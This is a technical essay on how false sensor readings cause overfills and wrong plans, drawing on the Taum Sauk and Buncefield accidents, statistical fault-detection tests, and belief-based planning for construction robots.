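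### Backup probes above the lowest part of the wall

The two backup probes near the top of the reservoir did not depend on the pressure sensors. When water touched a probe, it completed an electrical circuit that was meant to stop the pumps. In November 2004 the probes hung at 1,596.0 and 1,596.2 feet, below the lowest point of the wall's top edge, and they worked when the installers tested them.

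On 30 November 2004 the lower probe stopped a pump while the main sensors indicated 1,595.0 feet. The next day a contractor added a one-minute delay to prevent intermittent stops, and in a later e-mail he mentioned raising the probes. The records give different probe heights for the following months. By the end of September 2005 the probes were at about 1,597.4 and 1,597.7 feet, and the panel found no document or witness to explain why. One AmerenUE vice-president suspected that they had been moved there in a single step, because the cables had tape marks for the original and final positions but none in between.

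At its final height, the upper probe was above the top of 33 wall panels. In February 2005 the contractor had also changed the program so that the backup responded only when both probes had been wet at once for a full minute. Previously, either probe would have been enough. He later said he wanted the logic to match a change he had made to the probes near the bottom of the reservoir. As a result, water had to pour over the wall for some time before the backup would respond.

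An AmerenUE employee came close to discovering the problem on 7 October. He wrote that the probes were seven and four inches below the top of the wall, so the lower one should have reacted on 27 September, when the water was four inches below the top. He was evidently treating the wall as level, but it was a foot higher at the probes than at its lowest panel. If the water was four inches below the top of the lowest panel, it was still about nine inches below the lower probe.

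FERC calculates that if either probe could have stopped the pumps after ten seconds, the lower one would have kept more than 3.6 inches of water from going over the wall. But that probe was about five inches above the lowest panel, so it would still have acted too late to prevent overtopping. The backup's main defect was its height, although the wiring and the delay made the overtopping worse.

On 16 September 2005 a programmer also left two letters out of a signal's name, so the probes could no longer stop Unit 2, one of the two pumps. Whether this mattered depends on which pump ran last, and the panel's report is inconsistent about how the pumps stopped. According to two passages, Unit 2 stopped automatically and the operator stopped Unit 1 by hand, but according to a third, the operator stopped Unit 2 by hand. Unit 1 ran last in the appendix timeline. If so, the programming error made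 no difference, as the panel concludes, because the probes could still have stopped Unit 1 if the water had reached both of them.

### Buncefield: a gauge that stuck

The Competent Authority's *Buncefield* (2011) gives the findings of a joint investigation of the explosion by the British safety and environmental regulators. At 18:50 on 10 December, petrol from a pipeline began to flow into Tank 912, which could hold 6 million litres. At 03:05 the next morning, the level on the control-room screen stopped rising although the tank was still filling.

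The supervisors controlled filling by waiting for three alarms that should have sounded as the tank got full. All three took their level from the stuck gauge, so none could sound. The supervisors also had only one screen for the gauging system, and Tank 912's window was at or near the back of a stack of other windows.

The tank was overflowing by 5:37, about two and a half hours after the gauge had stuck. If the pipeline delivered 550 cubic metres an hour to this tank throughout, it added about 1,400 cubic metres, nearly a quarter of the tank's capacity. Shortly before the explosion the flow rose to 900 cubic metres an hour, and nobody told the supervisors. They had no direct data on the flow in that pipeline, and could close it quickly only by telephoning another terminal or using an emergency control on a neighbouring site. The red emergency stop button on their screen had never been connected.

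More than 250,000 litres escaped. A white vapour cloud spread to about 360 metres across. People outside the depot and waiting tanker drivers saw it and warned the staff. Someone pressed the fire alarm at 6:01, which started a water pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud. The explosion injured more than 40 people but killed no one, partly because the neighbouring industrial estate was quiet early on a Sunday. The fire burned for five days and spread to more than 20 tanks.

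The gauge had stuck 14 times since the tank came back from maintenance at the end of August. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle, and sometimes called Motherwell Control Systems, the maintenance contractor. Motherwell never properly identified the cause. Staff often did not log these episodes because the gauge worked again afterwards, and the operations manager did not know how often it stuck.

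### A safety switch that its own test could disable

Tank 912 also had an independent switch, set above the three alarms, that should have sounded its own alarm and closed the valves. A lid floated on the petrol inside the tank. If the lid rose to the switch, it would lift a hanging weight, which would raise a magnet and trip the switch.

Technicians tested the switch with a lever on the outside. Lifting the lever simulated the lid reaching the switch, and returning it to horizontal put the switch back in service. The manufacturer, TAV Engineering, also sold a version for detecting low levels, which technicians tested by pushing the lever down. On a high-level switch like the one at Buncefield, the lower position served no purpose and disabled the switch.

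A padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal. TAV did not make this clear to its customers, and Motherwell's staff installed the switch without the padlock, apparently because they thought it was there to prevent tampering. The lever could then be left in the lower position after a successful test, or fall into it later, and the switch would not work. After the accident, TAV added a pin that stopped the lever from going below the horizontal.

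### What the two accidents have in common

At Taum Sauk, the sensor readings still rose with the water but were about 4 feet too low, so a larger margin might have prevented the overflow. At Buncefield, the level reading stuck below every alarm setting, so lowering the settings by a few centimetres would have helped only if one of them had fallen below the stuck reading.

The accidents also differed in that Taum Sauk's pump stopped because the false level reading had nearly reached the intended value, while at Buncefield no reading ever indicated that filling should stop.

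Staff at both sites knew that the main measurement was unreliable, and they relied on temporary fixes. AmerenUE's staff responded more carefully. They had worked out that the readings were too low and changed the stopping level to allow for it. At Buncefield, supervisors restored the gauge each time it stuck, but they didn't know why it was sticking. One supervisor asked for a second high-level switch because he no longer trusted the gauge. The supervisors also sometimes used a small alarm clock to remind them when a tank was nearly full.

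Both backups had passed tests. At Taum Sauk the installers had lowered the probes into water to show that they would stop the pumps, and at Buncefield the lever had tripped the alarm circuit. These tests showed that the devices worked once triggered, but not whether rising liquid would trigger them before it overflowed. That depended on the height of the wall at Taum Sauk and the final position of the lever at Buncefield.

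The wish to avoid false alarms contributed to the accident at Taum Sauk. The delay reduced nuisance trips, and someone defended the height of the probes in an internal e-mail by saying that waves would not set them off. Each change had an immediate benefit, and its drawback would matter only if the main sensors failed. There is no sign of the same motive at Buncefield, where the trouble came from a confusing design and poor communication between the manufacturer, installer and operator.

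An independent limit on filling is useful only if it stays independent and in working order. At Buncefield, the gauge was unreliable and the switch was frequently disabled. The Competent Authority points out that each problem made the other device more important. Management did not consider the two problems together.

### How far these plants resemble mobile robots

The reservoir and the fuel depot were fixed installations with simple controls and no planner, so a robot excavator would not fail in exactly the same way. But the basic control loop is the same, so an excavator whose weighing system reads low can overload a truck just as the pumps overfilled the reservoir.

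A robot's remote supervisor can be in much the same position as the operator at Bagnell Dam. The supervisor can intervene, but a sensible intervention can still be wrong if the screen shows only the machine's own estimate. Cameras help when they show the quantity being estimated. For example, a camera pointed at the truck, rather than at the excavator's tracks, could reveal that the truck is full.

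Digging also shakes an excavator's sensors, much as pumping apparently shook the pipes at Taum Sauk, and two sensors mounted on one bracket can shift together. But unlike a fixed sensor, a mobile machine can sometimes measure again from another place. For example, the Spot robot's detour around a wheelbarrow probably helped it read more tags.

Mobile machines also deliver material in separate loads, so the software can check before each new load. It usually has more time to do this than the eight minutes between the first overtopping at Taum Sauk and the stopping of the pump. Software can make a comparable check using a pump's running time, so the advantage of mobile machines is their slower pace rather than being able to count loads.

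A gravel-collecting robot differs from Taum Sauk in where its material can come from and where harm can occur. Taum Sauk's pumps could take water only from the lower reservoir and send it only to the upper one, so engineers could have worked out in advance where an overflow would go. A robot whose readings show too little gravel may be able to drive to another pile, dig in a new place or order a delivery. Its store may also have no rim, so surplus gravel can spread over more ground without an overflow that makes the mistake obvious. One machine moving gravel is very unlikely to cause a disaster on the scale of a burst reservoir, but it could go on collecting material for longer before anyone noticed.

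## Detecting a false reading

Software can detect a false reading only by comparing it with the range of physically possible values, the sensor's own earlier readings, other sensors, or a calculated expected value. The simplest comparisons need one sensor and a few lines of code, but they miss many of the faults that make a machine overfill or overload.

### Checks on a single sensor

A range check rejects any value that the quantity cannot have, such as a water level above the roof of the tank. A rate check rejects changes that are too fast to be real. If v is the fastest rate at which the quantity can change and Δt the time between readings, the rate check raises an alarm when

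|y(t) − y(t − Δt)| > v·Δt

A stuck-value check raises an alarm when a long run of readings is exactly the same. It works because noise usually changes the last digit of a healthy sensor's readings. The check is prone to false alarms on sensors with coarse resolution or heavy smoothing, whose output can stay the same for minutes when nothing is wrong.

Suppose a tank is filled to 3 metres and its gauge suddenly sends zero. The reading passes the range check, because zero is valid for an empty tank, but the rate check catches it. If the gauge instead jams at 3 metres, its readings pass both checks, and only the stuck-value check might detect the fault. If the gauge drifts slowly, its readings pass all three checks.

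*Real-Time Sensor Fault Detection in Drones* (Roshanski, Roshanski and Kalech, 2024) examines about 17 hours of recordings from a real quadcopter for three signs of a sensor fault. A stretch of readings is "constant" if its values are identical, "drift" if it keeps rising or falling, and "abrupt" if it changes suddenly by a large amount. Healthy sensors can also produce all three patterns. For example, a barometer's readings drift when a drone climbs steadily. The method therefore also calculates which sensors' readings normally rise and fall together. The version that learned the drone's normal behaviour from data was best at both catching faults and avoiding false alarms.

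The natural check on a level gauge is whether the pump is running. A constant level is normal when the pump is off, but when the pump is running, it means that the gauge is stuck, the pump isn't moving any fluid, or the tank is leaking as fast as it fills.

### Voting among several sensors

When a tank has three level gauges, the software has to combine their readings into one value. If they read 8.1, 8.0 and 2.0 metres, the average is 6.0 and the median, the middle value, is 8.0. An error e in one gauge shifts the average by e/3, so a large enough error can shift it any distance. If only one gauge is wrong, the median stays within the range of the two healthy readings. However, when all three gauges are healthy and have normally distributed errors, the median's typical error is about 16 percent larger than the average's.

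Switches that report only "full" or "not full" need a different rule, such as stopping the pump when at least two out of three report "full". The figures in the table are based on the assumption that the switches fail independently, and that each has a 1 percent chance of missing a full tank and a 1 percent chance of reporting "full" when the tank is not full.

| Rule for stopping the pump | Chance of missing a full tank | Chance of a needless stop |
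|---|---|---|
| Any one switch is enough | 0.0001% | 3% |
| At least two must agree | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| All three must agree | 3% | 0.0001% |

Two-out-of-three voting is popular because it keeps both missed detections and false alarms rare. At Taum Sauk, a contractor changed the rule for the two backup probes so that both had to detect a full reservoir, where previously either one was enough. If each probe independently has a 1 percent chance of missing a full reservoir, that change raises the chance that the pair misses it from 0.01 percent to about 2 percent.

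The computer scientist Keith Marzullo devised a method for combining readings from sensors of unequal accuracy. Each sensor gives an interval that contains the true value if the sensor is healthy. If at most f of n sensors are faulty, at least n − f intervals contain the true value. The software sorts the endpoints of all the intervals and sweeps from the lowest to the highest, counting how many intervals cover each point. It then returns the shortest interval that includes every point covered by at least n − f of the sensors' intervals.

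Software might have three estimates of the load on a truck: 17 to 19 tons from a scale, 21 to 23 from the excavator's cylinder pressures, and 20 to 22 from a lidar measurement of the pile's volume. If at most one is wrong, the load is between 21 and 22 tons, where two intervals overlap, and the scale is faulty. If the scale instead gives 17 to 20.5 tons, it also overlaps with the lidar, between 20 and 20.5. Either the scale or the cylinder-pressure estimate could then be the wrong one, so the method returns 20 to 22 tons. If no two intervals overlapped, the software could report that at least two estimates were wrong, which taking the median would not reveal.

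### When sensors fail together

All of these rules assume that most of the sensors are right. A common-cause failure breaks that assumption.

At Taum Sauk, all three level sensors hung in one pipe, and the final displayed level was 1,593.7 feet when the water was probably near 1,597.7. If the three sensors had read 1,593.6, 1,593.7 and 1,593.8, and a fourth on a separate mount had read 1,597.6, the median would have been 1,593.75. A rule that discards the outlier would have removed the only correct reading. The average, about 1,594.7, would have been closer but still 3 feet too low.

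Something like this may have happened at the plant in September 2005, when staff stopped using the sensor that reportedly read higher than the other two. If the superintendent's e-mail is correct that it read higher, that sensor was probably the most accurate of the three.

One remedy is to give each mount one vote, regardless of how many sensors it holds. All the sensors in the pipe then share one vote, and the separate sensor gets another. A difference of almost 4 feet between the two readings doesn't show which is right, but it is a good reason to stop pumping until someone has checked the water level in person.

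Shared causes can make simultaneous sensor errors much more likely. If three sensors each have a 1 percent chance of being wrong at a given moment and fail independently, the chance that at least two are wrong is about 0.03 percent. If one failure in ten instead comes from a shared cause that makes all three wrong, that cause alone contributes 0.1 percent, more than three times the independent figure. Adding sensors on the same mount would not reduce that contribution.

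*Real-Time Kinematics-Based Sensor-Fault Detection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Verma and Bernstein, 2023) lists this among the drawbacks of duplicate sensors, along with cost, weight and power use. The alternative is to calculate the same quantity from different measurements.

### Comparing a reading with a prediction

The size of a residual means little until the software knows how large it normally gets. The standard test therefore takes the difference between the reading y and the prediction ŷ, squares it and divides by its normal variance σ²:

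T = (y − ŷ)² / σ²

The residual's variance must include both the uncertainty of the prediction and the noise of the sensor. If the healthy residual follows a normal distribution, T, the squared residual divided by this variance, exceeds 6.63 in only 1 percent of checks. This limit comes from the chi-squared distribution, which describes sums of squared normal errors. To test several independent residuals together, the software adds their T values and uses a higher limit, which is 9.21 for two residuals and 11.34 for three.

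Taum Sauk makes a good worked example, because on the last night the level reading did not rise for about twelve minutes while both pumps were running. Each pump could move up to 3,000 cubic feet of water a second, according to Hendron and colleagues, and the Southeast Missourian's *Report shows Ameren Corp. moved alarm gauges before dam collapse* gives the reservoir's area as 55 acres, or about 2.4 million square feet. At full flow the water should therefore have risen by

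2 × 3,000 × 3,600 / 2,400,000 = 9 feet an hour

or 1.8 feet in twelve minutes. The reading rose by nothing, so the residual is −1.8 feet. Assume a standard deviation of 0.2 feet, which allows for a pump flow that is 10 percent off and about an inch of sensor noise. Then

T = 1.8² / 0.2² = 81

This is twelve times the limit. The test would have crossed 6.63 after about three and a half minutes.

The conclusion holds even under much less favorable assumptions. Late in the filling, one pump raised the water by a foot in about fifteen minutes, which suggests that two pumps would raise it by 8 feet an hour, giving a T of 64. If the standard deviation were 0.58 feet, the error that FERC's staff thought possible even for properly mounted sensors, T would still be 9.6. The new liner had also reduced leakage to about 5 cubic feet a second, too little to explain the flat reading.

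This test would have caught only part of the error. It compares rises, so any error already present when the twelve minutes began cancels out. The 1.8 feet is close to the two feet by which the investigators think the sensors moved that night. But the test would have missed the 4.2-foot gap that the powerhouse gauge had shown the previous morning. To find an old, steady offset, the software needs a second measurement of the level itself.

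The alarm would probably also have sounded long before December, because since August the readings had been erratic when two pumps were running. Staff might have traced the alarms to the loose pipe or widened the limit until the alarms stopped.

Nobody could have run this test from the control room at Buncefield, because predicting the tank level requires the inflow rate, which the supervisors did not have.

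### Small errors that last

An alarm limit on single residuals detects small errors slowly. Suppose an excavator compares the weight of each bucketful with a prediction from its volume, and the weighing system starts to read low by one standard deviation of the normal residual. With an alarm limit of three standard deviations, each bucketful has only a 2.3 percent chance of raising the alarm, so detection takes about 44 bucketfuls on average. At five bucketfuls a truck, the excavator has loaded nearly nine trucks by then.

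The cumulative sum test adds up the evidence instead. Let z be the residual in standard deviations, with a shortage counted as positive. After each reading the software updates a running sum C:

C = max(0, previous C + z − 0.5)

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) test can detect a sensor that has started to read low. It keeps a running sum that starts at zero and can't go below it. For each reading, the test adds the number of standard deviations by which the reading falls below its expected value, then subtracts 0.5. It raises an alarm when the sum passes 5. If the sensor is healthy, the shortfall averages zero, so the sum tends to fall by 0.5 per reading and keeps returning to zero. If the sensor reads low by one standard deviation, the sum grows by 0.5 per reading on average and takes about 10 readings to reach 5.

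| Bucketful | Shortage z, in standard deviations | Running sum C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 3 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| 7 | 0.3 | 3.6 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 4.7 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 5.1 (alarm) |

No single bucketful comes near the limit of three standard deviations, and the seventh looks normal. The cumulative sum detects the fault faster and also gives fewer false alarms. If the software keeps a second sum for readings that are too high, the pair gives a false alarm about once in 465 readings, compared with once in 370 for the three-deviation limit. The limit is faster for large jumps. It detects a shift of four standard deviations in 1.2 readings on average, while the cumulative sum needs about 2, so it makes sense to run both.

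Both tests need a prediction that the faulty sensor has not already corrupted. When an estimate absorbs a lasting error, as HEAP's cabin angle does within seconds, the next prediction moves towards the false reading and the residual shrinks, so a test that starts too late will miss the fault.

### Working out which sensor is wrong

Software can run several predictions side by side, each leaving out different sensors. The pattern of residuals, the differences between predicted and measured values, then helps to identify the faulty sensor. *Multiple sensor fault diagnosis for safe navigation of autonomous surface vessels* (Dhyani, van der El and colleagues, 2026) develops such a scheme for autonomous ships.

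In their first test case, one set of equations predicts the ship's position and heading from the satellite receiver, the gyrocompass and the forces of propellers and rudders. It never uses the measured velocity. A second set predicts heading and velocity from the gyrocompass, the inertial unit and the same forces, and never uses the satellite position. Each kind of fault should therefore push a different group of residuals over their limits:

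| Residual | Satellite position faulty | Gyrocompass faulty | Velocity faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position, first set | Over | Perhaps | Normal |
| Heading, first set | Normal | Over | Normal |
| Heading, second set | Normal | Over | Over |
| Velocity, second set | Normal | Normal | Over |

The software continually recalculates the limits, setting each to the largest residual that noise, wind and shallow water could cause, given an assumed maximum for each of these conditions. As long as conditions stay within those maximums, there are no false alarms. But a fault whose effect stays under the limit goes undetected, and assuming a higher maximum for wind lets more faults go undetected.

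The researchers simulated a pusher tug with barges in a strong wind. They added a gyrocompass fault after 200 seconds and a satellite receiver fault after 500, and the scheme detected each within about 0.1 seconds. Large faults are easier to detect, however, and each of these was at least as large as the average true measurement. The final diagnosis did not settle whether the gyrocompass alone was faulty or the satellite receiver was too, because a heading fault can disturb the position residual by itself.

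The second simulation, of an electric passenger ferry, more closely resembles a stuck gauge. The velocity data froze at its last value, as it might after a network failure, and the scheme took 13 seconds to detect the fault. A frozen reading starts out correct and becomes wrong only as the true value changes, so the scheme would take even longer to detect a stuck gauge on a tank that fills over several hours. Dhyani and colleagues built the ferry's model from data logged on a Dutch river but have yet to test the scheme at sea with waves and tides.

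Modeling how a ship responds to its propellers takes work, and an excavator pushing through unknown soil is harder to model. Verma and Bernstein need no such model because they use only the geometry of motion. If a vehicle drives in a straight line, its position differentiated twice must equal its measured acceleration, regardless of the engine or the ground. With extra terms for turning, they get six such comparisons for a ground vehicle and nine for an aircraft. If one sensor is faulty, the pattern of mismatches shows which one. If two or more fail at once, the method still detects a fault but cannot identify the sensors responsible.

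While the vehicle drives straight, differentiation removes any constant offset in its measured position, as it removed the old offset in the Taum Sauk calculation. The method is therefore better at finding a sensor that has started giving wrong readings than one that has been wrong all along.

Camera faults are harder to detect, because a camera can fail to see something without being broken. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (Han, Taheri and colleagues, 2025) starts from simple health tests, such as counting the distinct points the software can find in an image. A low count may mean the lens is damaged or the camera is pointing at a blank surface. For each possible fault, the software calculates the test results it would expect, then raises the probability of the faults whose expected results match the real ones.

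If two explanations fit equally well, the robot can move to tell them apart. In the example, turning towards a detailed surface should raise the count if the lens is sound. The software searches for the movement that would best separate the explanations, with a penalty for straying far from the planned path. In a demonstration, a space robot changed its orientation and correctly distinguished sensor damage from a moving scene and from poor viewing conditions. The method assumes only one fault at a time, and it needs trials in which somebody deliberately creates each fault, to provide the software with expected results.

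Heavy machines are well suited to testing a sensor by moving, which a fixed level gauge in a reservoir cannot do. An excavator can lift an empty bucket and check for an offset by seeing whether the scale reads zero. Lifting a block of known weight would also reveal a wrong scale factor.

### The cost of checking often

A false-alarm rate that sounds tiny can be unusable on a fast sensor. Inertial sensors may report 1,000 times a second, according to Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*. If the software tests every reading and 0.1 percent of healthy readings fail, it raises

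1,000 × 0.001 = 1 false alarm per second

To limit false alarms to one a day at 1,000 readings per second, only about one healthy reading in 86 million may fail the check. If the noise is normally distributed, the limit must rise from 3.3 to 5.7 standard deviations, and the check will then miss most errors between those two values.

Requiring three failures in a row reduces false alarms with less of a drawback, since it delays detection by only a few thousandths of a second. If successive errors are independent, a false alarm occurs about once every twelve days. On a working excavator they are unlikely to be independent, because a jolt that disturbs one reading also disturbs the next few hundred. Engineers therefore have to measure the false-alarm rate on the machine during real digging.

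Even one false alarm a day may be too many. If a machine works around the clock and has a real sensor fault once every 1,000 hours, there will be about 42 false alarms for every real one. A supervisor who has driven out to the site forty times for nothing will be tempted to dismiss the next alarm or have the alarm limit raised.

### How many false sensors are too many

Control theorists who study sensors under attack have worked out how many false sensors software can tolerate in the worst case. Suppose a machine has p sensors and up to s of them may report anything at all. The software can be sure of recovering the true state only if the readings would still determine that state after the removal of any 2s sensors. If every sensor measures the same quantity, this means

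p > 2s

Three gauges can cope with one false gauge, and five can cope with two.

Suppose two possible states of the machine, A and B, would produce different readings on only 2s of the sensors, and those sensors are divided into two groups of s. If the true state is A and the first group falsely reports what it would report in B, the software receives the same readings as if the true state were B and the second group falsely reported what it would report in A. No algorithm can tell the two cases apart, whatever its design or training data.

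Detecting that a reading is false is easier than working out the true state. To detect up to s faulty sensors, the remaining readings must still determine the state after any s sensors are removed. With p identical gauges, p > s is therefore enough. Two gauges can reveal that one of them is false but not which one. If the three sensors in the pipe at Taum Sauk and one accurate separate sensor had all fed the same program, it could have detected the fault but could not have determined the true level from the readings alone.

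These limits describe the worst case, in which the false readings agree with one another and with some possible state of the machine. Sensors that fail independently seldom produce such readings. If two gauges out of three fail for different reasons, they will usually show different wrong levels, and the software will at least detect that no two agree. A slipping mount comes much closer to the worst case, because every sensor on it gives nearly the same wrong but plausible reading.

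### A correct reading that the software rejected

The Japanese company ispace lost its first Moon lander in April 2023 because of a check meant to protect it. SpaceNews reports that during the descent, the altitude calculated from the lander's inertial sensors had come to match the reading from its laser rangefinder. The lander then crossed the rim of a crater, and the ground below it dropped by about 3 kilometres. According to the newsletter Moon Monday, the rangefinder correctly measured the sudden increase in altitude.

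The software compared this reading with its own estimate and treated the rangefinder as faulty because the gap exceeded the allowed limit. ispace's *Landing Anomaly Identified for Future Mission Improvements* (2023) explains that the company had included this filter to keep the lander stable if the rangefinder broke. The software then ignored the rangefinder, completed the planned braking and calculated an altitude of zero when the lander was still about 5 kilometres up. The lander kept descending at less than 1 metre per second until its fuel ran out, and then it fell. The crater rim accounts for only about 3 kilometres of the 5-kilometre error. Drift in the inertial estimate may explain the rest, but ispace does not say so.

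The size of a residual does not show whether the reading or the prediction is wrong. Here the prediction was wrong because it did not allow for the shape of the ground. Rejecting a single reading would have done little harm. But once the software stops using a sensor to correct its estimate, the estimate stays wrong, and every later correct reading produces a residual as large as the first.

Giving a rejected sensor a second chance would be an improvement, since a sensor whose readings jump once and then change smoothly at the expected rate is probably working. But the level sensors at Taum Sauk could show much the same pattern, with a false jump followed by a normal rise. Telling the two cases apart requires information from outside the sensor, such as a map of the crater or a second way to measure the water. ispace had changed the landing site after completing its main design review in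 February 2021, and it concluded that its simulations had not adequately represented the terrain along the new route.

The company's second lander made a hard landing in June 2025. According to Han and colleagues, its rangefinder began to give wrong altitudes in the last few kilometres. A more tolerant filter might have saved the first lander but would have made the second more likely to accept the wrong altitudes.

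## How a planner turns a false shortage into a wrong plan

When a false reading gets past the checks, a planner can work exactly as its programmers intended and still send the machine to do the wrong work. Suppose a robot that builds block walls pumps mortar from a hopper that holds 500 kg. The hopper was full at the start of the shift and the robot has dispensed 120 kg, so about 380 kg should be left. Then the level sensor sticks and reads empty.

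### From an empty reading to an unneeded delivery

Many planners work with facts and actions. An action has preconditions, which are facts that must be true before the robot can carry it out, and effects, which are the facts it changes. For example, a precondition for placing mortar is that the hopper contains some. If the software records the hopper as empty, this precondition fails, and the planner searches for actions that would put mortar in the hopper.

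| Step | In the software | On the site |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | The level sensor reports 0 kg | The hopper holds 380 kg |
| Accepted fact | "The hopper is empty" | The fact is false |
| New subgoal | Fill the hopper before laying the next block | The hopper has room for 120 kg |
| Refill | Fetch 500 kg from the store | 380 kg would spill |
| Take reserved stock | Only 200 kg in the store is free, so take 300 kg set aside for a stairwell | The stairwell crew loses its mortar |
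| Reorder | Order 300 kg to replace it | Nobody needs the delivery |

The original task, laying blocks with the mortar on board, needed none of the last three actions. Each of them follows correctly from the false shortage that the planner had accepted as fact, so an engineer who checked only the plan's logic would find no mistake. The software had the figure that should have stopped it, the 120 kg dispensed, but no rule in the planner connected that figure with the level in the hopper.

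### The cut-off between evidence and fact

Sensors supply evidence of varying strength, but planners of this kind accept only statements that are true or false, so a program between them has to apply a cut-off. *Autonomous construction using scarce resources in unknown environments* (Magnenat, Philippsen and Mondada, 2012) describes how this worked on a small robot at EPFL, the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, that built towers from 6-centimetre polystyrene cubes.

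The robot kept a map of 2-centimetre cells, each with a probability that it contained part of a cube. The software grouped neighbouring cells with high probabilities and classified a group as a cube if it covered more than 32 square centimetres. A real cube covers 36, or nine cells. If the map showed exactly that footprint, losing one cell would reduce the area to 32 and remove the cube from the planner's facts, and the planner would have no record of how close the decision had been.

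In five trial runs, the robot's cube count was correct in 72 percent of measurements (1,008 of 1,394), even after the robot had explored for 20 minutes. It had the most difficulty with distant cubes because its tracks shook the camera.

The robot needed three cubes to build a tower. In one test, its side of a ditch had only two, so it dropped both into the ditch as a bridge and fetched three from the far side. This was the right plan and worked in eight of ten attempts, but it took 12 minutes on average, compared with under 5 for a tower built from nearby cubes. A miscount could lead the robot to choose the same plan when it already had enough cubes. If each side had three cubes and the robot overlooked one on its own side, it would use up two cubes to reach others it did not need.

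Before ordering any construction, the researchers guarded against this by watching the map until it looked stable, which usually took 5 to 10 minutes. Once a plan began, the robot stopped updating its map of cubes because the cube it was carrying blocked its camera and front sensors, so any miscount at the start would have lasted until the plan ended.

### What one empty reading is worth

Suppose that 2 percent of checks on the mortar robot find a truly empty hopper. The sensor reads empty in 99 percent of those cases, and in 1 percent of the cases where there is mortar left. In 10,000 checks, 200 hoppers are empty and 198 of them read empty. Of the other 9,800, 98 also read empty. The probability that a hopper is empty, given an empty reading, is therefore

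198 / (198 + 98) = 0.67

The sensor is right 99 percent of the time, but one in three of its "empty" readings is false because full hoppers are much more common than empty ones.

Let refilling a full hopper cost 100 (for spilled mortar and cleaning), carrying on with an empty one 20, and a reliable check 2. Refilling an empty hopper counts as free, since the job requires it anyway. The expected costs are:

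- Refill now: 0.33 × 100 = 33
- Carry on: 0.67 × 20 = 13
- Check first: 2

A planner that treats the most likely state as a fact would choose to refill the hopper, the most expensive option. With these costs, refilling beats carrying on only when the probability that the hopper is empty is above 83 percent. Checking beats both when that probability is between 10 and 98 percent.

The 2 percent is an average over the whole shift, regardless of how much mortar the robot has used. If only one hopper in 1,000 is empty after 120 kg, the same reading gives a 9 percent probability that the hopper is empty. Carrying on then has an expected cost of 1.8, slightly less than the cost of checking. The correction comes almost entirely from subtracting the mortar dispensed from a full load, which works provided that the hopper was full at the start and the dispensing meter is right.

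The check has to use a different physical method from the level sensor. The robot could weigh the hopper, or run the pump for a second and see whether mortar comes out. Even if the check is wrong 5 percent of the time in either direction, independently of the level sensor, the total expected cost is about 4.3. A second level sensor caked in the same mortar would be useless, and the total would be 15, made up of 2 for the check and 13 for carrying on.

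### Reading a stuck sensor again

An obvious response to a surprising reading is to take another one. Each new reading changes the odds that the hopper is empty by the rule

new odds = old odds × P(reading | empty) / P(reading | not empty)

If the sensor's errors were independent, a second empty reading would multiply the odds of a real shortage by 99 and raise its probability from 67 to 99.5 percent. Refilling would then have an expected loss of 0.5, so the robot would refill without checking.

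A stuck sensor repeats the same value whatever the hopper contains. After one empty reading, a second is therefore practically certain whether or not the hopper is empty. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the probability that the hopper is empty stays at 67 percent. Software that treats the two readings as independent will wrongly raise that probability to near certainty.

*Sensor Validation Using Dynamic Belief Networks* (2013) models intermittent and persistent sensor faults separately. An intermittent fault corrupts some signals, while a persistent one corrupts all of them, as when a detector is wired backwards and always reports the wrong direction of travel. Rereading the sensor helps only against intermittent faults. Suppose that half of the mortar robot's false empty readings come from intermittent faults and half from a stuck sensor. A second empty reading nearly rules out an intermittent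 fault and raises the probability that the hopper is empty to about 80 percent. Further empty readings leave it there, below the 83 percent at which refilling makes sense.

### Planning over beliefs

A planner that treats its recorded facts as certain will leave out checks when it searches for the quickest plan. If the software has recorded the hopper as empty, for example, inspecting the hopper takes time without bringing the robot closer to its goal. Some planners partly address this by letting a fact be true, false or unknown. But "unknown" covers everything from near certainty to pure guesswork, and the right action may depend on how likely the fact is to be true.

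The standard method for planning with degrees of certainty is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought it from operations research into artificial intelligence. The programmer supplies a list of possible states, the actions, the probability T that an action turns one state into another, the probability O of each observation in each state, and a reward for each action in each state. The software never takes any state as given. It keeps a belief state b, which assigns a probability to every possible state, and after action a and observation o it computes

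b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) × Σ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | a, b)

The sum predicts where the action has led, the factor O weighs each state by how well it explains the observation, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1. The planner then chooses the action that achieves the maximum in

V(b) = max over a of [ r(b, a) + γ Σ P(o | b, a) V(b′) ]

The expected immediate reward is r, and γ, a number below 1, gives less weight to later rewards. Checking the hopper has a small negative r and does not change the mortar. Its benefit is in the second term, because the belief after the check will support a better decision whatever the result. In the mortar example this benefit is 11, the difference between the 13 for the best action without a check and the 2 for the check. The planner needs no special rule for checking because, as Kaelbling and colleagues point out, every action can both change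 the world and provide information. Running the mortar pump for a second, for example, does both.

A well-known example of planning with unreliable observations has two doors with a tiger behind one of them. Opening the safe door earns 10 points, opening the tiger's door loses 100, and listening loses 1 and gives the correct side 85 percent of the time. The best plan is to keep listening until the tiger has been heard two more times on one side than on the other, when there is a 97 percent chance that it is on that side. If listening is only 65 percent reliable, the difference has to be five. Without explicit probabilities, a language model may not listen at all, as *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) found with GPT-4o.

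Exact solutions are impractical for most real machines because the computation grows too quickly with the number of states. *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions* (2013) describes a method that needs less computation. An ordinary planner makes the plan, and a separate calculation determines which preconditions are worth checking as the plan runs. The calculation uses the chance that each precondition has failed, the resources needed to check it, and the improvement that a better plan would bring. For the mortar robot, this would mean checking, just before the refill, that the hopper is empty.

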